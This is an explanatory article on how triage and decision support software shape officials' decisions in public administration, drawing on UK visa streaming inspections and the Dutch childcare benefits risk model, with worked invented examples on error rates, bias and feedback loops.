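# Decision support and triage automation in public administration: how they differ in practice

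## Two ways software can shape an official's decision

When someone applies for a visa, a benefit, a building permit or a school place, a public employee reviews the file and grants or refuses the application. Public bodies now use software in much of this work. Some programs decide cases by themselves. Others leave the decision to a person and act on the case earlier, in one of two ways. A *triage system* sorts cases into groups, called *streams*, that are handled differently, so that one file gets a brief look and another a long one. This sorting is also called "streaming" or "routing". A *decision support system* gives the person deciding a case a score, a recommendation or a summary to consider alongside other information.

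Either way, an *official* makes the formal decision. Here, "official" means the public employee who handles or decides the case, whatever the local job title. But what the software did beforehand can change many decisions, even in an office where officials decide every case.

### Decisions and discretion

*The Administration and You* (2024), a Council of Europe handbook on the principles of administrative law, uses "administrative decision" mainly to mean a decision that a public authority takes about one or more particular individuals, on matters such as tax, public housing, passports or building permits. Some of these decisions leave the authority no choice, as when it must grant a licence to an applicant who meets the conditions. Others involve discretion, the freedom to choose whichever of several lawful solutions the authority considers most appropriate. *Discretionary power (Administrative)*,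 a glossary entry from ACA-Europe, an association of European administrative courts, defines discretion to include the choice whether to act at all. An office exercises that choice when it investigates one claim and leaves the next one alone.

Officials also need judgement where they have no discretion in this legal sense. It may be clear that a forged payslip defeats a claim, but someone still has to work out whether the payslip is forged. Risk scores are mostly relevant to judgements of this kind.

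The Council of Europe's handbook excludes decisions that relate solely to an authority's internal organisation or functioning. Deciding which official handles a file, and how long they have for it, fits this description only if it does not affect the result, which is a question of fact about each system. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) recounts that the UK Home Office treated its visa-sorting tool as an internal matter, saying that it only allocated applications.

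### Deciding, sorting and informing

Software can decide a case alone, sort cases for officials, or inform the official who decides. In the migration offices that Palmiotto studied, software decided alone only in the applicant's favour. For example, Norway's Directorate of Immigration uses software to grant clear-cut family immigration and citizenship applications, while caseworkers handle the rest. This is *automatic approval*, a favourable finding by software on a point that no official has examined. It can cover a whole application, as in Norway, or a single condition within one.

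Public bodies seem to use software to assist officials more often than to replace them. For *Automated Decision-Making in NSW*, Weatherall, Henman and colleagues (2024) surveyed state departments and agencies in New South Wales, Australia. Respondents reported 136 systems, most of them in use and nearly all the others planned or in development. The systems included 45 structured tools that lead an official through a decision and 24 fully automated rule-based systems. These figures are rough because only 77 of the 206 bodies answered, and they described their own systems.

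The usual umbrella term, "automated decision-making", covers all three roles. The New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026) applies it to any digital technology that assists a decision. But according to the NSW Ombudsman's *A map of automated decision-making in the NSW Public Sector* (2024), some agencies wrongly assume that if a person is involved anywhere in the process, a system doesn't count as automated decision-making or raise the same legal questions.

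The umbrella term is too broad to explain how software affects a case that a person decides. *Explaining algorithms and automation*, Reuben Binns's 2019 guide for lawyers, distinguishes fully automated systems, which decide and act without human input, from decision support, which gives a human decision-maker information, such as a risk score for a parole officer. Binns then described an arrangement that fits neither category, in which an initial automated stage may determine which official assesses a case. Even if a person decides every case, that stage determines "the type and quality of human judgement" each one receives. An experienced official with an hour and a list of mandatory checks gives a different sort of judgement from a new recruit with five minutes. Binns warned that automation early in a process may fetter discretion later in it, meaning that it restricts an official's choice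 where the law has left one.

Binns and Michael Veale developed this observation into a longer argument in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), about "multi-stage profiling systems", in which manual and automated steps follow one another. Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, contrast these with single-step systems, where data goes in and a decision comes out. In a multi-stage system, the amount of human involvement can vary by stage and by outcome.

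Binns and Veale identified five complications in applying Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's rule on solely automated decisions, and these also arise in the everyday work of offices. People may examine cases adequately overall while one subset gets no human examination. It may be unclear whether the decision is made at the scoring, the sorting or the signature. A system may seriously affect some people and not others, which makes it unclear whether to judge it by its potential effects or by its effect on the person complaining. An early step may rule out an outcome that the official would otherwise have reached. Finally, focusing on the last step draws attention away from the earlier ones. Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2022, thought this last complication was perhaps the most significant, because earlier automated steps shape the final decision-maker's options.

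Foreclosure can happen without any pressure on the official. If the quick stream has no step for requesting bank statements, the official in that stream decides without them but can judge the available evidence quite freely.

Binns and Veale also give an example of decision support from outside government, in which an employer scores job candidates and reads each score alongside the application. If the employer used the same score to sift the applications first, it would be running a triage system. The classification depends on what an organisation does with the output, so the same software can be used for either.

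### Sorting work and casting suspicion

Palmiotto, a legal scholar in Berlin, used Derya Ozkul's survey of technology in European migration and asylum offices to divide these uses of software further, into automated triage, automated suspicion and automated evidence.

Automated triage, in her narrow sense, organises the office's own work. By March 2023 the UK had received more than 7.2 million applications under its settlement scheme for European residents, and software assigned them to caseworkers, sending the more complex cases to more senior staff. Automated suspicion flags people for investigation. Since 2019 the Home Office has used a tool that sorts couples who plan to marry into green and red groups by the risk that the marriage is a sham. Couples rated red can face interviews, home visits and a delay of up to seventy days before the wedding.

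Automated evidence is output that an authority uses to prove a fact. Palmiotto's leading case concerns two sisters, Asha Ali Barre and Alia Musa Hosh, whom Canada had recognised as refugees from Somalia. The refugee tribunal revoked their status after concluding that they were Kenyans who had entered on study permits under other identities. Its primary evidence was a comparison of photographs by facial-recognition software. In a milder example, Germany's immigration authority uses dialect software to analyse a recording of an asylum seeker's speech. The result, such as 60% Levantine Arabic and 20% Gulf Arabic, goes into the case file.

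The settlement software and the Home Office's marriage tool both sort people into groups. The marriage tool is called a "triage model" in the Upper Tribunal's *PLP v IC* (2024), a dispute over the release of documents about it. Palmiotto objects to the name because it draws attention away from what the tool is for. Hospital triage sorts patients by how urgently they need care, whereas a red rating on a marriage leads officials to investigate the couple. The rights at stake in the two systems also differ. A settlement applicant whose file goes to a senior caseworker has suffered no intrusion, but a couple under investigation may have to answer questions about their sex life. Authorities who investigate someone also need grounds specific to that person. Statistical patterns are a poor source of such grounds, and the marriage tool relies on risk factors such as the age difference between partners.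 Palmiotto argues that suspicion has to be individual and reasonable even when software generates it.

Palmiotto does not conclude that sorting work is harmless. She quotes a European Commission presentation that came closer to that view, rating automated case management as low risk on the grounds that officials who received the wrong cases would redirect them by hand. This is plausible when cases are sorted by skill, since a junior caseworker who opens an unusually complicated file can see that it belongs with someone else. It is much less plausible when cases are sorted by scrutiny, because a file wrongly placed in the quick stream looks, on a quick reading, like the others there. She compares this to a patient who gets a green code instead of a red one.

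Her distinction between triage and suspicion is hard to apply in practice, and her own overview lists both the marriage tool and the UK visa tool under triage. Both are triage systems in the wider sense, since the software determines how the office handles the case. Her distinction still matters within triage because it identifies the *flag*, a mark by which a triage system sends a case for extra checks or investigation. Automated evidence is the most influential form of decision support, since its output goes to the official deciding the case, who may treat it as proof.

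### One score, used two ways

Suppose an office has 1,000 applications, 9,600 minutes of staff time, and a model that gives each application a risk score. If the office uses the scores for triage, officials spend 6 minutes on each of the 700 low-scoring applications and 18 minutes on each of the 300 high-scoring ones, but never see the scores. If it uses them for decision support, officials spend 9.6 minutes on every application and see its score on the cover.

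The score will sometimes be wrong. A *false positive* is a sound case that the software marks as a problem, and a *false negative* is a problem case that it passes as sound. Binns illustrated both errors with a drawing of offenders and a model that predicts who will reoffend. The model wrongly marked 3 of the 14 people who did not reoffend, a false positive rate of 21%, and missed 6 of the 24 who did, a false negative rate of 25%. If the office's score has the same error rates and 160 of the 1,000 applications are unsound, the results are as follows.

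| Score | Sound | Unsound | Minutes per file, triage | Minutes per file, decision support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (300 files) | 180 | 120 | 18 | 9.6 |
| Low (700 files) | 660 | 40 | 6 | 9.6 |

The score helps identify unsound applications, though most applications with a high score are sound. An application picked at random has a 16% chance of being unsound. That chance is 40% for an application with a high score and just under 6% for one with a low score.

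One of those 180 applicants might be a woman whose application is sound but whose irregular income resembles that of people who turned out badly in the past. Under triage, her file goes to the slow stream, where an official spends 18 minutes on it. This may do her no harm beyond a wait, since the official has more time to establish that nothing is wrong. But the official is also more likely to notice minor defects that many honest files contain, such as a misspelt address or a missing page. If the official refuses her over the missing page, the refusal rests on a real defect, and the official can truthfully deny having relied on any score. Some of the 660 sound applications in the quick stream also lack a page, but officials are less likely to notice in the six minutes they spend on each.

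Under decision support, the same woman's application gets the same 9.6 minutes as everyone else's, and the official sees "high risk" before reading any of it. An official who knows the figures in the table will treat the rating only as a reason for some care. One who assumes that a high score means an unsound application shows *automation bias*, which is giving a computer's output more weight than the other evidence warrants. A related error is *confirmation bias*, which is looking for evidence that fits a rating already given, or giving such evidence more weight. Her irregular income, which the official might have passed over in an unscored file, now seems to confirm the score. But the official can also read her explanation, conclude that the score is wrong and approve the application. This is called an *override*, a departure from what the software assigned or recommended. If the office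 keeps the score with the file, anyone who reviews a refusal can at least ask what part the score played.

The opposite error, which gives low scores to forty unsound applications, has different effects. Under triage, officials spend six minutes on each, and the office will probably approve most of them and never look at them again. Under decision support, officials spend more time on each, but they also see a reassuring score on the cover.

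Triage may still be the better use of the score. Staff spend 18 minutes instead of 9.6 on each of the 120 unsound applications that the model flagged, and if long examinations find much more than medium-length ones, the office will detect more problems for the same money. The burden falls on the 180 sound applicants in the slow stream, whose files take 3,240 minutes, about a third of all staff time, and on whoever bears the losses from the 40 unsound applications that the model missed.

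Triage also makes its own mistakes harder to count. If the office learns the truth only about the files it examines at length, it can discover the 180 false positives, but its records will show the 40 false negatives as correct approvals. The problem of learning the truth only for cases someone chose to check is called *selective labels*. Decision support with equal time for every file reduces this problem but does not eliminate it, because officials may search harder when the score is high.

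### Three questions that tell the kinds apart

Official names are a poor guide, as the marriage tool shows. Three questions about a system's use do better.

1. Does the output change who decides the case, or what the office checks?
2. Does the official deciding the case see the output?
3. Can that official undo its effect?

For the office's triage system, the answers are yes, no, and only in part. The official in the slow stream can approve the woman's application but cannot undo her wait or give the other 700 files the same examination. The official in the quick stream could ask for more time on a file, but would first need a reason to doubt it, and would seldom find one in six minutes. Hiding the score is also unreliable, because officials who receive only 18-minute files will soon guess why and work with a rating in mind.

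For the decision support system, the answers are no, yes, and formally yes. Officials may disregard the score, but whether they do depends on how much time they have, whether they know the error rates, and whether a manager expects a written justification for each override. They may trust the score too much, but Binns pointed out that they may also systematically under-rely on a computer's output and so ignore good information. They may also follow a high score for applicants from one group and discount it for applicants from another. A score with equal error rates for both groups would then still lead to unequal decisions.

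For some systems, the answer to both of the first two questions is yes. The marriage tool selects couples for investigation, and according to Palmiotto its rating is also available to the caseworker if one of them later applies for permanent residence. The same red rating is therefore a flag before the wedding and decision support some years after it. The first question can also be hard to answer for software that looks like pure decision support. Weatherall and colleagues note that a decision support system can close off options for the official. For example, if a summary omits a document, the omission changes what the official checks, even though the official sees the summary itself.

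## UK visas: sorting applications into green, amber and red

From 2015 to 2020 the UK Home Office used software called the streaming tool to sort visa applications into green, amber and red. It was a triage system, because the colour affected who handled an application, how long they had for it and what they checked. But the official deciding the case also saw the colour, so it could influence their judgement directly. Most of the public evidence about the tool comes from two Independent Chief Inspectors of Borders and Immigration, David Bolt and later David Neal, whose inspectors visited the offices to watch the work, interview staff and read files.

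### From application form to decision

People applying to visit the UK filled in an online form, then gave fingerprints and handed in documents at an application centre. The application then went to a decision-making centre, such as the ones in Istanbul and in Croydon, south London. According to Bolt (2017), *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, an assistant there entered the application on the computer, and the tool put it through a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions that ended in a rating. Green meant low risk, amber meant that the evidence was thin or evenly balanced, and red meant that the applicant's circumstances made refusal more likely. Istanbul also had a "super green" rating for applications that needed little or no judgement.

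The Home Office never published the questions. Managers told inspectors that they fed the tool data on known abuses, such as visitors breaking the conditions of their visas. Replying to a later inspection, the Home Office (2020) said the tool used a list of nationalities, risk data from its intelligence staff, and local features that those staff had linked to a particular type of risk. Direct discrimination because of nationality is normally unlawful under the Equality Act 2010, but a minister can authorise it in immigration work, and the list set out which nationalities officials could lawfully examine more closely. The Home Office refused to release more, arguing that applicants could use the details to manipulate the system and that publishing the list would damage relations with other countries.

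By early 2018 every office was using a third version, which Bolt (2020), in *An inspection of the Home Office’s Network Consolidation Programme*, described as a database that added up points. It scored an applicant's nationality, the immigration problems recorded among similar applicants over the past twelve months, any match with a local risk profile, and details such as age and travel history. The total determined the application's colour. In such a system, nationality can push an application from one colour to another, even if it doesn't always decide the result, so two people with the same job, income and travel plans may be given different colours.

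The colour then affected which official decided the application. Croydon trained some assistants to decide the lowest-risk applications, and gave them less instruction on parts of the work than regular officials received. By 2019 junior officials in Sheffield were deciding green and amber applications from students and workers, while officials one grade above them decided the red ones. Amber and red applications also got extra checks, which the Home Office calls "enrichment". An official might verify a document, check whether the applicant had left on time after earlier trips, phone an employer or interview the person in the UK sponsoring the visit. A manager had to review any decision that went against the colour.

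### Minutes per application

Each office had a daily benchmark, the number of decisions it expected from a fully trained official. The table shows Croydon's benchmarks for visit visas and its results for January and February 2017.

| Stream | Decisions expected per day | Minutes per decision | Applications | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 75 | 5.9 | 13,560 | 3.64% |
| Amber | 35 | 12.7 | 3,662 | 18.92% |
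| Red | 25 | 17.8 | 6,421 | 51.41% |

The minutes are based on a working day of 7 hours 24 minutes (a fifth of a 37-hour week) spent entirely on decisions. Officials also had emails, meetings and photocopying, so the minutes are upper limits on the time the benchmarks allowed. On the same basis, Istanbul's benchmark of 100 super green decisions a day left less than four and a half minutes for each.

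Actual output could be higher still. Istanbul reported an average of 137 decisions per official per day in October and November 2016, which Bolt calculated as just over three minutes per decision. Managers said they had borrowed staff from elsewhere and some people may have worked slightly longer days, so the true average time per decision may have been a little longer. Bolt thought that three minutes gave even an experienced official little time to consider the evidence, especially in amber and red cases.

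Croydon later gave its officials more time per application. By the 2018–2019 inspection, it expected each official to decide 54 green, 27 amber or 22.5 red visit applications a day, which allowed about 8, 16 and 20 minutes per application. Red applications still got well over twice as long as green ones.

### The approvals that managers did not review

Managers had to review decisions that went against the tool's rating. An official needed a manager's agreement before approving a red application, and managers also reviewed refusals of green ones. In January and February 2017, Croydon's officials approved about 3,120 red applications and refused about 490 green ones, so the rule applied to just over 3,600 decisions. Croydon had five managers to review them instead of the agreed eight. That comes to about 18 reviews per manager per working day, on top of their other duties, and managers told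 inspectors that they had been unable to do any random checks.

Over the same two months, officials approved about 13,070 green applications, 55% of all visit applications in the table. Managers did not have to review these approvals, because the decisions agreed with the colour. If an official missed a forged bank statement in a six-minute check, no manager would have had a reason to open the file.

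A manager who later reviewed an approved green application would have found little on file, because guidance told officials to keep no copies of documents and to explain the decision in a note instead. Inspectors read the notes on 40 visit visas that Croydon had approved and judged 25 of them incomplete or generic. Thirteen used much the same stock paragraph, which included the words "Streamed Green. Risk assessment – Low" and so made the colour part of the recorded justification for the decision.

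The stock paragraph could also be false. In one amber case, a man applied to spend three months with his wife in the UK. His bank statements did not match the income he claimed, and his wife, who was to pay for the trip, had just over £400 in her account. The official approved the visa and used a version of the paragraph to record that extra checks were complete. When inspectors asked about these checks, the Home Office replied that nobody had done them.

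Refusals of red applications, about 3,300 in the two months, also matched the colour and did not go through this review. Refused applicants received a letter giving reasons, but visitors could not use administrative review, the Home Office's procedure for correcting officials' errors. Inspectors examined 49 visit refusals at Croydon and disputed 11, but did not report the applications' colours. The Home Office reversed three of the disputed refusals, upheld one and agreed to reassess the other seven.

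If a label biases officials, they will wrongly approve some green applications and wrongly refuse some red ones. Croydon's rule had managers review the opposite decisions, which were refusals of green applications and approvals of red ones. The rule also made it easier to agree with the tool than to override it, because an official could refuse a red application and move on but had to find one of five busy managers to approve it. Inspectors did not measure whether this discouraged approvals.

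In its reply to the 2017 inspection, the Home Office denied that its reviews had failed to deal with bias. It said a new regime, introduced in April 2017 after the inspectors' visits, had daily random checks that would include green approvals. Random checks are the right remedy for this gap if there are enough people to do them. An internal exercise at Croydon in September 2018, quoted in Bolt's later report, recorded that eight managers could give only "light-touch reviews" to the decisions of 45 staff that summer. The review rules also still included the comment that "Green cases should normally fall to be issued". Separate guidance on the tool warned against setting expected approval rates for each stream because they might lead to unconscious bias.

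### The colour or the applicants?

Croydon refused red applications fourteen times as often as green ones. Bolt was concerned that confirmation bias might turn the system into "a de facto decision-making tool", with officials looking for reasons to refuse red applications and approve green ones. Staff told inspectors that they treated the colour as a guide. Yet when inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to defend them by citing the colour, as if a prediction about an application were evidence of what it contained. Years later, a Home Office manager told inspectors that "under the old system, red was refuse and green was issue" (Neal, 2023, *An inspection of visit visa operations*).

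Croydon approved almost half its red visit applications. In August 2019 Bolt watched an official there approve two linked red applications after checking the purpose of the visit and the applicants' work and income. Croydon was then approving 55% of red applications from African visitors and 99.5% of green ones. Bolt concluded that officials did not refuse red applications automatically, but was less sure that they assessed every green one on its merits. The figures support both points. An official who approves 99.5% of green applications, at 54 a day, may be reading each one properly, but the approval rate would be much the same if they weren't.

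The gap in refusals is weak evidence of bias, because a tool that identifies weak applications ought to produce one. The published table also can't be used to work out how many decisions were wrong. Suppose a careful examination of every file would have led Croydon to refuse 10% of green applications and 35% of red ones (both percentages are invented). Then in two months it wrongly approved at least 860 green applications and wrongly refused at least 1,050 red ones. But if a careful examination would have produced the actual refusal rates of 3.64% and 51.41%, there need not have been any errors.

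Other figures in the 2017 inspection suggest that the label did not have a simple effect on decisions. Among people applying to settle in the UK, Croydon approved a higher share of red applications (72%) than amber ones (62.5%). The benchmark for these cases was 12 a day, or 37 minutes each, and the colour may matter less when officials have time to read the file. But settlement is a different kind of decision because it depends heavily on specified documents. Bolt also gave no case numbers, so the percentages could be based on only a few files.

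To separate the tool's effect from the applicants' risk, researchers would need to compare similar applications given different colours. The cleanest method would be to give two groups of officials copies of the same files, with equal time and the same checks, and show the colours to only one group. Any difference in refusals beyond chance would then be due to the colours. A third group that saw no colours but had only six minutes per file would show the effect of rushing.

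Staff in Croydon described an occasion when the temporary deletion of a single question turned some applications amber that would normally have been green. The applicants were no riskier than before, but their files got more scrutiny. Their refusal rate could have helped show whether the stream affected decisions. A rate near the usual 4% or so for green applications would have suggested little effect, and one closer to 19% a large effect, though the comparison could not have separated the effect of the label from that of the extra time and checks. Staff remembered the episode for the additional work it caused, and Bolt reported no comparison of the refusals.

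The points system in the third version offered another way to test whether an applicant's stream affected the chance of refusal. Applicants just above and just below a boundary are nearly alike, so a sharp jump in refusals there would come mainly from the change of stream.

These comparisons all measure how often officials refuse applications, and none shows which refusals were right. To find that out, the Home Office would need to give a random sample of green approvals the full scrutiny that red applications receive. It could also use travel records to check whether visitors from each stream left on time, but those records cannot show what refused applicants would have done, a problem known as selective labels.

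### The alleged feedback loop

The press criticised the tool in 2019. The charity Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI) and the digital rights group Foxglove spent a long time obtaining information about how it worked, according to the Digital Freedom Fund (2020), which supports litigation on digital rights. In early 2020 they brought a legal challenge, arguing that the tool contained feedback loops and discriminated unlawfully by race, which includes nationality under the Equality Act. In a statement reported by the technology news site DIGIT, JCWI described a vicious circle in which biased enforcement and visa statistics kept countries on the list of suspect nationalities.

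An invented example shows how such a loop could work. Two countries, A and B, each send 10,000 applications a year, 1,000 of them unsound. Only country A is on the list, so its applicants get longer examinations. The shorter examinations for country B's applicants find fewer of the unsound applications, but also fewer small defects in sound ones.

| Invented figures | Country A, on the list | Country B, not on the list |
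|---|---|---|
| Unsound applications refused | 800 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 |
| Sound applications refused | 360 of 9,000 | 90 of 9,000 |
| Recorded refusal rate | 11.6% | 3.9% |

Each year the office reviews its list and keeps every country with a refusal rate above 8%. Country A stays on and country B stays off, although their applicants are equally honest, and each review seems to confirm that the list is right. The office wrongly refuses 270 more applicants a year from country A than from country B. It could discover the mistake by examining a random sample of applicants from both countries in the same way, because the two refusal rates would then be about equal.

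The loop occurs only if officials look harder for problems in some applications than in others and the list depends on what they find. It would be weaker if the list relied on events that officials don't detect by examining applications, such as asylum claims after arrival. If applicants from country A really did break the rules more often, the loop would be only part of the explanation, though unequal searching would still exaggerate the difference. Outsiders could not settle the matter for the real tool because the Home Office kept both the list and the risk data secret.

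The Home Office withdrew the tool in early August 2020, before any judgment, so no court ruled on whether the minister's authorisation covered how the tool used nationality, or on whether a feedback loop existed. JCWI said that the withdrawal "effectively concedes the claim", but the Home Office's own commitment was narrower. According to *UK Government Agrees to Stop Using Visa Streaming Algorithm*, a report from the American privacy organisation EPIC, the Home Secretary, Priti Patel, had undertaken to redesign the process and consider "issues around unconscious bias and the use of nationality". Senior managers later told Neal's inspectors that the challenge had made them reconsider their approach, and that the pandemic, which had cut the number of applications, was a good time to replace the tool.

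### Sorting by complexity

The first replacement was a short checklist that staff applied by hand. It asked about four favourable facts:

- recent travel to the UK or Ireland, or residence in most of Europe, within the past five years;
- a trip costing no more than a tenth of the applicant's annual income;
- two years in work, for either the applicant or whoever was paying;
- a stay of less than a month.

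An application with three of the four items on the checklist was "non-complex" and went to a junior official. All others were "complex" and went to the grade above. The checklist did not include nationality, though residence in Europe is related to nationality. In October 2021 the Home Office brought back a list of nationalities for closer examination, and the next month it automated part of the sorting.

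The Home Office's *Complexity application routing solution (visits)* (2023), the guidance for the system known as CARS(V), sets out three steps. First, the software compares the application with "risk profiles", combinations of features linked to past abuse, and with a table of details from fraudulent applications, such as telephone numbers and email addresses. A match makes the application complex and often leads to extra checks. If there is no match, the software looks for one strong indicator. A record of visiting the UK and leaving on time can make an application non-complex, while a declared criminal record makes it complex. If the application is still unsorted, the software counts how many of nine weaker favourable attributes it has. Three are enough for the non-complex stream, provided that officials can verify at least one of them from objective evidence or official records. All other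 applications are complex, so an applicant can be put in the slower stream just for having too few favourable attributes.

Under this guidance, a junior official can approve an application but cannot refuse it. If they have doubts, they must pass it to a higher-grade official, who can approve or refuse it. This protects applicants from refusal by the least experienced staff. It also makes the old comparison of refusal rates useless, since every refusal now comes from the higher grade. Anyone testing the new system for bias would have to track applications by their original stream, including those that later changed stream.

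"Complex" is milder than "red", and for many applications it just describes the work involved. In the first step, however, a match with a risk profile flags the application. The guidance forbids officials to base their assessment on the routing, but they can still see it. Staff enter the result in the casework system through a function called "Change risk rating" and give the reason as "outcome of streaming tool". Higher-grade officials can also open the risk profiles to see why the software sent them a case.

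### The 2023 inspection

Neal's inspectors visited Croydon and Liverpool in January 2023, a few months before that guidance took effect, when a simpler version of the system was in use. They found it generally sent work to the right grade. In a random sample of 100 applications, it had routed 96 correctly and one wrongly. The other three were routed correctly at first, but inspectors thought officials should have re-routed them later. In one week, Croydon found 80 to 100 forgeries in the applications the system had sent to its checking team, notably more than before.

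The Home Office gave inspectors 42 routing profiles. Forty-one sent applications to the complex stream, and one sent applicants of four low-risk nationalities to the non-complex stream. The profiles covered 21 nationalities. Only the low-risk profile relied on nationality alone, but some of the others were still broad. One covered everyone of a certain nationality who applied for a six-month visit visa at a particular type of location. The justification was that about 6% of matching applicants had claimed asylum after receiving a visa. The profile did not specify any checks, and inspectors could not see how it would help an official distinguish those applicants from the rest. The Home Office replied that sending a case to a higher-grade official was itself additional scrutiny.

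Other profiles were hard to apply. One covered people born anywhere in a region of tens of thousands of square kilometres. The software could identify them only by matching place names, which applicants spell in different ways, so it would miss some of them. The system also treated one age group as non-complex everywhere, while two risk profiles treated being in that group as a sign of risk.

Home Office policy required regular reviews of the profiles, but many were late. Of the 45 profiles inspectors counted here, three more than in their main analysis, 13 were past their review date by up to 65 weeks and another 13 had no recorded date. Ten of the accompanying equality assessments were also overdue. This matters for the feedback loop because an unreviewed profile keeps directing scrutiny at the same people after the original evidence has aged. The criteria for the new list of nationalities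 carry part of the same risk. A country can be listed because of asylum claims, but also because of refusals under certain rules, chiefly those against false documents and statements, which officials find more often where they check more.

Applicants with complex cases waited longer, although they paid the same fee. The Home Office aimed to decide standard visit applications within 15 working days. Among applications it received on 1 November 2022, 7% of non-complex cases took longer than that, compared with 48% of complex cases and 66% of those that officials had re-routed. The equality assessments had predicted a "minimal" effect on customer service, but inspectors did not consider that prediction reasonable.

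Re-routing is the main protection against false negatives in the quick stream. On the same day, junior officials re-routed 529 of about 3,600 applications, roughly one in seven, so they can catch some misplaced files. But they also had a reason not to re-route, because each had to complete 40 to 50 applications a day and re-routed ones did not count towards that target. In Liverpool, they were not told what happened to the cases they passed on, so they could not learn whether their doubts were justified.

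Inspectors also looked for confirmation bias. In 81 of the 100 sampled applications, they saw no sign that the routing had influenced the decision. In the other 19, the notes said the official had taken the routing into account, which officials described as standard wording. Several officials said they ignored the routing altogether. This is reassuring about what officials intended, but notes and interviews are not a good way to detect confirmation bias because it is largely unconscious.

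Some of the sorting took place outside the official system, where an audit of the software alone would have missed it. Staff at one office used a shared notebook containing what inspectors regarded as, in effect, risk profiles, some of them based on protected characteristics such as race, without an equality assessment. One office required officials to refer first-time travellers from Africa to a senior caseworker, and inspectors could not establish a legal basis for this. At another point in the process, staff disregarded non-complex ratings for applications from certain centres and gave them to higher-grade staff.

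The rules now required managers to review 10% of decisions in both streams each day, so approvals in the quick stream were no longer exempt. But inspectors found that the number of decisions actually reviewed depended on how many managers were free, and that it fell when new staff arrived, which is when mistakes are most likely.

### Where the routing applies now

The Home Office (2023) replied that it had already carried out four of Neal's five recommendations, including those on overdue reviews and unofficial practices. In *Visas*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Seema Malhotra (2024) confirmed that CARS(V) was the current system for visit visas and that neither it nor the streaming tool used artificial intelligence. Both are sets of rules and tables that staff can read and edit.

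The method has spread to other visas. Students have gone through a version of it since August 2023, according to the Home Office's *Complexity application routing solution* (2025). Home Office guidance from April 2025 extends the same kind of routing to marriage and family visas, and to people joining relatives who have protection in the UK. Families in these routes are applying to live together, so a wrong refusal or a long wait in the complex stream can harm them far more than it would harm someone planning a holiday.

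## Benefit fraud: choosing whose claim is investigated

A visa office decides every application, even if quickly, but benefit offices often pay claims that no official has read. Staff look closely only at claims that have been marked as suspicious. When software does the marking, it is a triage system with an unusually wide gap between its streams, because officials examine the flagged claims and may not examine the others at all. The Dutch tax administration, the city of Amsterdam and the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) have each built software that flags claims this way and leaves the decision on a flagged claim to an official.

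### The arithmetic of flags

In this invented example, an office receives 10,000 claims, 300 of them from people who are not entitled to the money. The office can check 1,000 claims before paying them. It could pick these at random or let a model choose.

| Method | Wrong claims found | Sound claims held up | Wrong claims paid unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random checks | 30 | 970 | 270 |
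| 1,000 flagged claims | 150 | 850 | 150 |

For the same amount of work, the model finds five times as many wrong claims as the other method and delays fewer sound ones. An office that has to choose between the two should use the model. But 85% of the claims it flags are sound, and half the wrong claims go unchecked.

There are so many false positives because wrong claims are rare. The model flags fewer than 9% of the sound claims, but there are 9,700 sound claims. A department can therefore truthfully say that its model is five times better than chance even though most of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. How much this matters depends on what happens after a claim is flagged. A flag may only delay a payment by an hour, but it can put a family in debt if it stops their income for months.

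### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch tax administration pays parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare. In 2013 it began scoring applications with a risk classification model trained on past applications that staff had labelled correct or incorrect. The highest-scoring applications went to an official for manual review.

One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The tax administration dropped it in 2018, and in 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded that using it had been unlawful and discriminatory. The authority later fined the administration €2.75 million for this and other uses of nationality data. A low household income also raised the score. Poorer families receive more of this benefit, so errors in their claims cost more, but scoring them higher directed checks at the people least able to manage without the money.

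Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that the reviewing official received no information about why the model had given an application a high score. The official therefore did not know what to check. An official who knew that the score reflected an unusual number of childcare hours could have asked the parent about them and accepted a good explanation. Officials also could not discount the effect of citizenship when they did not know it had raised the score.

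The model is best known for its part in the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Much of the damage came from the rules for recovering money. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and if they could not prove they had paid their full share, the administration could reclaim the whole year's benefit. In a hypothetical case, a family that had received €12,000 and could not document €300 of its own share would owe all of it back. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. The administration also refused ordinary repayment plans to parents it accused of intent or gross negligence.

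These rules applied however a family had come to the administration's attention. A separate anti-fraud team found many of its targets without the model. It investigated childminding agencies and stopped their clients' benefits.

The model helped choose who faced the rules. Suppose it was twice as likely to select one family as another, and both had the same €300 gap in their records. Under the Dutch rule, the first family ran twice the second's risk of a €12,000 bill. A proportionate rule would have reduced the bill to €300, but the first family would still have been twice as likely to receive one.

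### What a fair review leaves in place

Governments often defend flagging software by pointing to the official who reviews the flagged claims. In a variation on the earlier example, this official never makes a mistake, the 10,000 claims are split evenly between two equally honest groups, and the model flags one group's claims more often.

| Group | Wrong claims | Flagged | Wrong claims found | Sound claims held up | Wrong claims paid unchecked |
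|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (5,000 claims) | 150 | 700 | 90 | 610 | 60 |
| B (5,000 claims) | 150 | 300 | 60 | 240 | 90 |

The official decides all 1,000 flagged claims correctly. Even so, nearly 13% of group A claimants with sound claims have to wait and perhaps find more documents, compared with 5% in group B. The official can approve these claims but can't undo the delay, and can't correct the 90 wrong claims from group B that were not flagged. A wrong claim has a 60% chance of being caught if it comes from group A and a 40% chance if it comes from group B.

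The office's records, though accurate, will show 90 wrong claims in group A and only 60 in group B. Training the next model on these records could create a feedback loop like the one alleged in the UK visa system.

Checking fewer claims can increase the relative difference between groups' chances of being checked. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, studied systems that rank people for scarce help, such as housing. They showed that when an agency serves the top-ranked category first, the ratio between two groups' chances of getting help can grow without limit as resources shrink. The same mathematics applies to ranking people for unwelcome checks. Suppose groups A and B each have 5,000 claims. The 500 highest-scoring claims include 400 from group A and 100 from group B, and the next 1,500 are evenly divided. An office that checks all 2,000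 examines 23% of group A's claims and 17% of group B's. If it checks only the top 500, it examines 8% and 2%. The gap is six percentage points in both cases, but group A's claims go from being about 1.4 times as likely to be checked as group B's to four times as likely.

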